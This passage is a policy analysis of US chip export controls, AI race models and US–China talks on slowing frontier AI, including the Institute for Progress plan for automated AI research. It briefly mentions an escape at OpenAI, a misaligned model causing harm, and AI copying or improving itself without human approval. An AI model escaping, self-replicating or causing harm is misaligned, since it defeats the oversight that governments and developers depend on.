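A laggard with almost no chance of winning keeps racing in this model partly because racing is free. In reality, racing takes a great deal of money, electricity and skilled labour, and adding even a small cost to the example changes the result. Racing instead of pausing gains the laggard 0.088 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.024 at a gap of 0.4. If racing cost 5% of the value of a safe win, the laggard would race at the smaller gap and pause at the larger one. Chip controls that widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 would then lead the laggard to pause, which they can't do in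 the original version.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites economic research from the 1980s on this effect, in which companies that fall behind in a research race become discouraged. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, another forum post, describes a different reason for the laggard to stop. If the leader can win safely only when it has had time for safety work, a laggard that credibly drops out gives it that time. But this requires the laggard to fear the leader's carelessness more than its victory, and a government that has just lost its chip supply may not.

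Some evidence also suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but the risk to the person making it built up. The researchers conclude that unsafe choices came partly from early momentum, the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, and that attitudes to risk alone do not explain them. This is weak evidence about China, because the participants were not governments and each risked only their own payoff, but it gives some reason to doubt that a rival will calmly give up when its chances drop.

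Whether chip denial makes a rival give up or race harder depends on how much racing costs and how far behind the rival is. A country that can still catch up by cutting corners may well do so, but one that would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars for a tiny chance of winning has better uses for the money, unless it thinks losing would be intolerable.

### An older model of hostility and close races

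In the KU Leuven model, a country either races or pauses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose any level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe). Each team also has a capability c. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's hostility to its rivals. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

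When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can be careful only up to the point where the second team would gain by undercutting it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can win only by taking its own safety down to just under s − Δ. That would pay it about s − Δ, while letting the leader win pays s(1 − e). Setting the two equal gives the leader's level of safety:

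s = Δ ÷ e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e)

With a gap of 0.2 and full hostility, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. These numbers are not forecasts, but the ratio of the gap to hostility is useful for thinking about chip controls. Doubling the gap doubles the leader's safety level, and so does halving hostility. If controls double both the gap and hostility, the leader's safety level stays the same.

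The case for chip controls is stronger in this model than in the KU Leuven one, because the second team never wins and every increase in the gap lets the leader take more care. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 race model in which closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous.

The number of teams and what they know also affect the risk. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 0.4.

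| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 84% | 89% | 87% |

The danger rises with the number of teams in every column here, mainly because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. With a much higher μ, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Controls that drove some Chinese developers out would therefore reduce the danger in the cases shown here. If controls instead led China to merge its developers into one stronger project, there would be fewer rivals, but the gap between the top two might narrow.

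A higher μ also makes every case safer, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on precautions. If building frontier AI depends mostly on having an enormous number of chips, a country without them can't catch up much by being reckless.

The most surprising result is that the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. That is hard to arrange, since a company can test its own models. The realistic choice is between secrecy, where each developer knows only its own capability, and openness, where all of them know each other's. Secrecy is no safer in any row of the table, and it is riskier at moderate hostility. Chip controls probably encourage secrecy, because a developer with smuggled chips has good reason to hide them.

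Knowing that a rival is close only makes cutting corners more tempting if each team decides once, but in a race that unfolds over time, a team can watch its rival and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. A company that thinks its rival would never stop also has little reason to stop first. Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, when each company prefers to wait until the other has stopped.

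In Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 model, a racing laggard is not always a problem. Both companies face a disaster risk that depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits while the laggard races to catch up. The laggard adds no danger until it draws level, at which point both may pause. With fewer chips, it would take longer to draw level, which would give safety research more time to catch up. But in the same model, hiding new capabilities for a time makes joint restraint harder to sustain, which is a reason against the long release delays that would protect the US lead. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that their results might apply to the US and China.

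### What the models leave out

In the KU Leuven model, each country is one player. But American companies also race each other, and in the older model the leader's safety depends on the gap to the nearest rival. If that rival is another American company 0.1 behind, widening the gap to China from 0.4 to 0.6 does not make the leader more careful. Domestic rivals may be less hostile to each other than the two governments are, which would help safety.

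Neither model includes fast-following. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a laggard that progresses through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the laggard starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter, as hardware restrictions might, adds 1.5 months to that time, and halving the spread of ideas adds 2.9 months.

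Those interventions differ in size, and a 10% cut to either source adds about 0.6 months. But cutting compute slows research by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so slowing the laggard's research by a quarter would mean taking away about 44% of its research compute.

Gan's model also shows how chip controls could undermine an agreement by changing what each side expects from a race. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over the future if the agreement fails, and both are willing to keep up a monitored pause for almost 19 months. If the leader expects 55% instead, the pause lasts less than 11 months, because the laggard has less to gain by cooperating. But a laggard that needs longer to catch up is easier to deter from cheating. Chip controls could both raise the leader's expected share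 and lengthen the time the laggard needs to catch up. Gan varies these separately, so the results don't show which effect would be stronger.

Neither race model includes retaliation. Besides racing or pausing, a laggard that is losing badly could sabotage data centres or cut off minerals. In the worked example, an attack that brought the countries level and led both to pause would raise the laggard's payoff to 0.50, a gain of 0.29 at the smaller gap and 0.46 at the larger one, before subtracting what the laggard would lose by attacking. The laggard therefore has more to gain from an attack when the controls are more successful.

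*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument that chip controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Chinese companies can also design products that avoid American parts. If these responses were strong enough, chip denial would narrow Δ.

Finally, the models treat beliefs and capabilities separately, and a chip ban changes both. In the worked example, a laggard that puts the winner's advantage at 0.6 would pause if the leader did. If new controls convinced it that the United States means to use AI to dominate it, and it raised its estimate to 0.7, it would race, even if the controls had not yet reduced its chip supply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Controls could also raise or lower a rival's fear of catastrophe.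 A government might take American warnings more seriously if the United States also slowed its own companies, and it might dismiss them as a pretext if they came with a chip ban.

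## China's response and whether controls block an agreement

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on a Saturday in September 2026, and by Monday Chinese officials and state media had attacked it. The commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony", Stan reports. If both countries slowed down together, the United States would need much less of a lead, so it matters a lot whether chip controls make China refuse to join a slowdown.

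### Officials, newspapers and scholars

The foreign ministry's response was milder than the commerce ministry's, which is less well documented because it reached the public through the state-run Global Times. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a press conference that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He wanted all parties to work together on AI, but in his reported remarks he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Chen Yixin, a top security official, published an essay that weekend. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure.

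State media went further, with a Global Times editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, argued that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one share the aim of containing China. That is hard to reconcile with President Trump's statement, on the day Guo spoke, that efforts to slow AI were a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

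The Global Times also quoted individual researchers, but because it chose them, they are a poor guide to Chinese expert opinion as a whole. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that leaders who find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic's later six-week delay is a small counterexample. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thinks Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat those countries. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". That may explain why a ministry responded to a chief executive's essay as if it were American policy.

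### Why China might refuse to slow down from behind

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, made the argument that Amodei most needs to answer. In Stan's summary, Xiang argues that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, and openly hopes to widen the American lead.

A joint slowdown would keep the US ahead and require China to give up its chance of catching up. China might accept that if it were frightened enough of AI. But under Amodei's plan the gap would keep growing, because the controls would keep restricting China's compute while it held back. In the worked example with 16 times as much American compute, the US lead stays at 6.5 months if both countries halve their compute. If controls then took away half of China's remaining compute, the lead would grow to between 8 and 10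 months, even though China had kept its side of the agreement.

China also has reason to worry about what the United States would do with a longer lead. In his late 2024 essay, quoted at length by The Cairo Review, Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and isolate its worst adversaries until they gave up competing. A Chinese official who has read that passage is unlikely to believe the lead is only for safety research.

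Xiang's argument shows that China would want better terms, but it doesn't show that China would reject any deal. The Soviet Union signed treaties with the United States limiting nuclear weapons in 1972 and 1987, even though Western governments were restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. But the comparison also supports Xiang's argument, because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles by 1972, and the export restrictions covered computers rather than the weapons under negotiation. AI chips are both the restricted product and the main thing a slowdown would limit.

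The complaint is aimed at Washington as well as Amodei. In November, a China Daily editorial said Washington contradicts itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports. But China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) also called for more dialogue, so even this state newspaper did not make ending the controls a condition for talks.

Critics in the United States make a similar case. The Cairo Review essay blames American policy for the lack of an international safety regime. It also warns that as companies work more closely with their governments and publish less, neither country can tell how close the other is to a breakthrough, and a frightened government might attack first. The essay recommends permanent US–China talks on advanced AI, a full role for China in the international safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and places for Chinese companies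 in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.

### Controls as a reason to negotiate

Supporters of the controls can reply that pressure would lead China to negotiate. Amodei made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay, writing that countries shut out by the coalition would eventually find themselves "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", sharing the benefits of AI in return for no longer competing.

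Trading chips for restraint works only if Beijing wants the chips badly and Washington is willing to supply them. Beijing seems to want the controls to stop. When Trump visited Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping met him at the airport, a rare honour. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". But Beijing also told its companies to hold off buying the H200 chips that China was already allowed to have.

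Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls in place, but his plan offers China nothing in return. If the controls stay whatever China does, they give it no reason to agree. The United States can use a given restriction to preserve its lead or offer to lift it in exchange for a slowdown, but not both at once. It could keep the strictest controls and trade away the others, though Trump has shown little interest in trading them for safety. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he told Fox News that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China would not have to promise anything about AI to get them.

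China would also have to trust an American offer to ease chip controls. Washington can reimpose a control almost overnight, but Chinese developers could not recover the months they had lost by slowing down.

### What the two countries have agreed since 2023

Washington and Beijing have held several rounds of talks on AI, all of them with chip controls in force.

| Talks | Controls in force | Were chips on the table? | Result |
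|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | October 2022 rules, with tighter ones announced two weeks earlier | No | Both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| Biden and Xi, California, November 2023 | The same | Xi complained about export controls | They agreed to hold talks on AI |
| Officials in Geneva, May 2024 | The tighter 2023 rules | China protested against US restrictions | No joint statement, and no second round under Biden |
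| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | The same, with a larger package two weeks later | Not part of the understanding | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Best chips banned, H200 by licence | Not among the topics China listed | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
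| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | The same, plus the rule on remote access | Absent from Trump's opening remarks and China's account | A spoken understanding on military AI |

The September dialogue was part of trade negotiations. The other topics were tariffs, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, according to the commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi approved a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" a few days later, and that the White House said it would meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

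Bessent described its purpose in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alerts could be the most useful part, because in the KU Leuven model a laggard that fears catastrophe too little keeps racing, and credible news of an accident abroad might raise its estimate of the danger.

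The Shenzhen understanding is much vaguer. Bessent said afterwards that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Americans have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

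The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. There seems to be no public report that it took place, but the two governments could have met quietly or postponed the meeting rather than cancelled it.

### Do controls get in the way?

The controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. China signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks after Washington announced tighter rules, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote access rule took effect. The Cairo Review's first recommendation was a bilateral mechanism for discussing AI, and the two governments created one about a year later without ending the controls.

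But none of these agreements required either country to train a smaller model, use fewer chips or admit an inspector, so they are weak evidence about whether China would join a real slowdown while the controls remained. Geneva comes closest to being a case where the controls got in the way, but the two sides had not been discussing a slowdown there.

Some evidence supports the view that easing controls builds trust. Biden's officials kept tightening the rules and got one formal meeting on AI. The regular dialogue came after Trump had allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. He also put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen summit, saying "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." But the trade truce of October 2025 could explain the improvement just as well, and two presidents are too few to tell these causes apart.

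The bargaining argument is weaker than the argument about trust. China has made no public offer to limit its AI in return for chips. The clearest trade so far involved the H20 chip, for which Washington wanted rare-earth minerals.

The US government hasn't asked for a slowdown either. In February 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit and the United States refused. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Neither government has proposed a joint slowdown, so nobody can say that chip controls have blocked one.

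Political confusion may be a bigger obstacle for now. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, after which Jensen Huang stepped down as the company's chief executive. Chinese officials can see that Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, disagree about chips, and Guo said the officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

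### Rare earths as a counterweight

China has export controls of its own. It produces most of the world's gallium and refines most of the rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips, magnets and weapons. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington issued a large package of chip controls.

The two governments came closer to a serious break in late 2025. That September, the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. Like some American chip rules, these also covered certain products made in other countries. Within weeks, both sides suspended the measures as part of the trade truce, which now runs until January 10, 2027.

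In this bargain over controls, each government gave up a restriction to escape the other's, and AI safety played no part. The episode also suggests that the United States cannot simply isolate China until it accepts American terms, because China can retaliate quickly.

The truce is fragile. China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to expire in late November 2026. Its commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat the MATCH Act, the chipmaking equipment bill in the defence package, as "a pretty big red line". Supporters of a joint slowdown have to weigh the bill's effect on Chinese chip production against the risk that Beijing would retaliate and break off the dialogue.

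### China's own chips

China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so its wish to be self-sufficient predates the controls. The controls gave its AI companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, but the limits on chipmaking equipment made those chips harder to produce.

China's output of AI chips is still small. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Press reports in late 2025 said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming for about 500,000 AI chips. A 910C has roughly three quarters of the processing power of an H100, so Huawei's target equals fewer than half a million H100s. The H200s and similar chips that Washington had approved by May would have provided nearly twice as much processing power. Bessent thinks that China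 is "probably many years behind" in chips.

Beijing also defends Chinese chips abroad. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, notes that this makes the chips riskier for companies outside China, which could get in trouble with both governments.

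The United States can't withhold chips that China makes for itself, and those chips also make a later agreement harder to verify. To check whether China is keeping to a limit on compute, inspectors need to know how many chips it has. Nvidia and TSMC keep records of the chips they design, make and sell, which gives inspectors a starting total. Inspectors would depend on Chinese records or access to Chinese factories to count Huawei's chips, and a government planning to cheat would have reason to understate its output.

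Smuggling also makes China's chips harder to count. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, about two thirds of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Controls encourage both smuggling and domestic production, so the longer they last, the less certain inspectors may be about the size of China's stock. Legal sales alone would not solve this, because sellers may lose track of chips once they are in China. Limits on chipmaking equipment help in one respect, since they leave fewer Chinese-made chips to count.

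### Does China want to slow down anyway?

The Chinese government says AI must stay under human control, but it hasn't called for slower progress. Its main rules govern what companies offer to the public. Since August 2023, developers have had to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before releasing them in China. The rules exempt research and internal development, so they can delay a release but don't limit how capable a model a company may train.

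Beijing has also tended to regulate less when it feels behind. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that since 2017 the leadership has relied on technology for growth when it considered China vulnerable, and tightened political control when it felt strong. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the leadership gave companies more freedom to catch up. DeepSeek's success in 2025 restored its confidence, which favored tighter control, but a weak economy pushed it to prioritize growth.

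If the pattern holds, chip controls that keep China behind also make it less willing to restrain its own companies. The pattern is probably the best evidence that chip controls undermine a slowdown, because it concerns how Beijing behaves at home rather than what it tells foreigners. But it rests on only a few swings in policy, and the restrictions that returned when China felt strong were mostly ideological. A more confident government might censor chatbots more strictly without slowing AI research.

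Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement on limits that AI should not cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which is close to Amodei's concern about recursive self-improvement. Chinese scientists also attended a 2025 meeting on safety research in Singapore. But the companies that would have to slow down are China's leading AI companies, and according to The Cairo Review, none of them attended.

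Other Chinese scholars doubt that the race to superintelligence is worth winning. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts America's pursuit of "the singularity" with China's preference for practical uses of AI, and expects the American AI bubble to burst. He still wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, so he is not advocating restraint. Huang Ping, in an essay in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, thinks China should aim for approximate parity in the most urgent areas and does not need to crush its opponent.

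Huang's goal of parity would make a slowdown easier to agree on, because a country with that goal loses little by stopping when the two sides are level. It would also make chip controls a direct obstacle, since they are meant to prevent parity. A government that shared his view might accept limits that let China narrow the gap, for instance if American companies slowed first, but would have little reason to accept a permanent gap.

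Testing before release looks like the easiest place to start. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires some checks at that stage, and Bessent wants to compare methods. Agreement is more likely because neither side would have to give up chips or slow its research, but for the same reason the race would continue at much the same speed.

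## Plans to keep the lead now and prepare to slow later

Governments that don't want to slow AI development yet can still prepare to do it later. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies used an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to start preparing. Nine days later, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a plan to extend the US lead over China while preparing for an agreement with China.

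### What the letter asks for

The letter later had 1,324 signers, according to Simon Willison's weblog. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Nearly half of the first 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped write it (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

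In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers warn that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request is for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so they aren't asking anyone to slow down now.

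The letter does not mention chips or China. It also does not specify who would decide to slow down, what would trigger the decision, or whether chip controls should stay in place in the meantime. These gaps allowed people with incompatible views to sign. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) preserved the signers' public comments in *Pacing the Frontier*. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the US should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, wrote that China wanted to collaborate on safety and that the US should work with it.

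*America First*, a response to the letter, questions whether the effort has to be international. It points out that coordination is necessary only if China would otherwise overtake the US, and asks whether the US could pace AI alone.

### How close companies are to automating research

In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would be dangerous, and that the option to pace it is a good response. They think the first has empirical support while the other two rest more on qualitative arguments, but they consider the dangers serious enough to prepare for.

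Their best evidence concerns software engineering. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, has doubled about every seven months over the long run. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

Researchers also need to decide which experiments are worth running, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single comparison with two people, on a problem where success can be measured with a number. In a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, whereas OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

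Automating research might not speed up progress much. Fist and colleagues think full automation could only sustain the current trend if computing power runs short or new ideas become harder to find. OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But it expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks.

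*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside companies. Benchmarks also don't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research, which is what a government would most want to know before slowing development.

### Pacing that could still be faster than today

IFP doesn't recommend slowing down now, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new medicines, and the evidence of danger is still uncertain. It proposes an "if-then" version of pacing, in which the government and the companies would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, strengthening society's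 defences, or getting existing AI into wider use.

This is much weaker than the slowdown Amodei wants, since Institute for Progress researchers say progress could still be much faster than today's. Suppose automation would make American progress ten times as fast as it is now, but pacing held it to three times. The US would still pull further ahead if China had not automated its research. The US would fall behind only if China also automated and accepted no limit.

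IFP sets five criteria for its recommendations, and two of them explain most of its caution. A policy should have few downsides or clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous, and it should not systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries. A slowdown by the US alone would probably meet neither criterion.

Another argument for preparing early is political. If something goes badly wrong, voters will demand action, and a government without a plan may choose a crude measure. IFP's example is a proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow research but also take away computing power that could help solve other problems.

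### The 23 recommendations

| Area | Recommendations | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public information about automated research | 1–2 | Knowing when to slow |
| Government expertise and intelligence | 3–5 | Both aims |
| Guidelines for very rapid progress | 6 | Planning a slowdown |
| Verification technology | 7–12 | Making an agreement possible |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | 13–14 | Making a slowdown less necessary |
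| The US lead | 15–21 | Keeping ahead of China |
| Work with China and other countries | 22–23 | Preparing an agreement |

The recommendations on chips start from IFP's estimate that the US can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. Approved sales, smuggling and cloud rentals explain much of the difference. The White House says that Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of the report, using advanced Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. Manufacturing is another gap in the controls, because the US doesn't enforce rules meant to stop companies such as TSMC and Samsung from making AI chips for possible Chinese front companies.

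Recommendation 15 would extend controls on chipmaking equipment to all of China, particularly for immersion lithography machines, an older generation than EUV. Recommendation 16 would close the four gaps, partly through the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Recommendation 17 would help companies fight distillation, which IFP treats as another potentially large way to increase the lead. Recommendation 18 would have chipmakers track their customers so that the Commerce Department could build a chip registry.

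IFP thinks these measures could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times and, in the best case, extend the lead from about eight months to more than two years. Under the logarithmic assumption used earlier, a hundredfold advantage would give a lead of 22 to 30 months if Chinese companies gained nothing from fast-following. They will almost certainly gain something, so two years looks closer to an upper limit than to the likely lead.

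Under Recommendation 19, the government would help write security standards to protect model weights from theft by foreign states, and would build a highly secure data centre to test the standards. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that a small version would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. Companies could also test dangerous models there, with less risk of another escape like the one at OpenAI.

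Recommendations 20 and 21 would help companies build more data centres. IFP cites a projection that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. It wants Congress to speed up grid connections and permits, and to create industrial zones in places that volunteer for them. Developers there would pay for new power supplies and sign enforceable agreements on local benefits. Many communities currently oppose new data centres. Fourteen states are considering moratoriums, and New York has paused permits for the largest ones.

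The last two recommendations are about diplomacy. Under recommendation 22, Washington would use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to develop shared guidelines for managing automated research, and to discuss which verification methods each country would accept and who would do the checking. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Recommendation 23 would bring in other countries with national AI institutes. An agreement needs them because American and Chinese developers both use large numbers of chips in third countries.

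IFP wants this groundwork even if the US lead grows, because the lead won't last forever. IFP estimates that training becomes at least ten times more efficient every year, so dangerous capabilities will eventually spread to developers with far fewer chips.

### Measures that serve both aims

Security is the easiest measure to reconcile with both goals, because theft would undermine both the US lead and a slowdown. But security can conflict with inspection. IFP notes that some verification equipment gives attackers new ways into a data centre, so it recommends separate pilot facilities for security and for verification.

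A chip registry would help officials find smuggled chips now and give inspectors a starting count later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that a US–China deal could build on the existing licensing system, with both countries sending auditors to the factories. That would be a big change, because China would have to trust the American records and open up its own. Under export controls, only the US needs to trust the count, and China gains by hiding chips.

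Better government expertise also serves both aims. IFP proposes giving CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside frontier companies. CAISI's staff, who would be useful even without a slowdown, could measure the gap with Chinese models and tell officials when American research was approaching a threshold.

Verification research doesn't help keep the lead, but it affects how much AI work a slowdown would disrupt. Institute for Progress researchers say that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better methods might let them limit dangerous research while other AI work continued. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification, so recommendation 7 calls for a consortium of government and industry to fund it.

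### More data centres and a wider gap

The drive to build data centres fits less well with preparing to slow down. IFP can reply that data centres don't have to be used for AI research. Under its version of pacing, companies would move chips to serving customers, and extra capacity would let them do more paid work. But they could move the chips back just as easily. If both countries promised to use their chips only for existing models, the US would still have ten times as much compute as China to use if it broke the promise, or a hundred times as much if IFP's other recommendations worked.

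China would then need very reliable warning of cheating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this might become hard once AI is very capable, because a delay of even days in destroying a cheating country's compute could be fatal. The problem gets worse if either side builds more capacity before an agreement.

Each new data centre also creates opponents of a later slowdown, because its owners and lenders stand to lose money if Congress restricts how it can be used. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market already depends on expectations about AI.

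IFP expects a wider gap with China to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. It may be right about guidelines, which require little of China and which the two governments could discuss while the controls stay in force. The argument seems weaker for limits on research, because none of the 23 recommendations offers China more chips, or any other relief from the controls, in return for restraint. Washington would be trying to multiply its compute advantage tenfold while asking China to help design the rules for a slowdown. In Gan's model, an agreement is shorter when the leader expects to do better if it fails.

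The timing may not work either, because controls on equipment take years to have much effect. If automated research became dangerous in 2028, the US might be negotiating with a lead closer to today's than to IFP's two years. Closing off chip rentals and smuggling would take effect faster.

### Waiting too long and acting too readily

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the letter is far too weak. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he argues that security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that the signers should have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Even some signers, including David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, doubt that a slowdown can be negotiated fast enough.

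A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September calls on frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification, because AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. Amodei, who had asked for tools in July, also asked for a slowdown in September.

IFP's plan is vulnerable to this objection because crossing one of its thresholds would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, which commits nobody to act. Some of its example thresholds would also come very late, such as an AI system that can break widely used encryption, or an incident in which a misaligned model has already caused a certain amount of harm. IFP doesn't present these as actual proposals, but it leaves CAISI to set better ones, which is the hardest part of an if-then policy.

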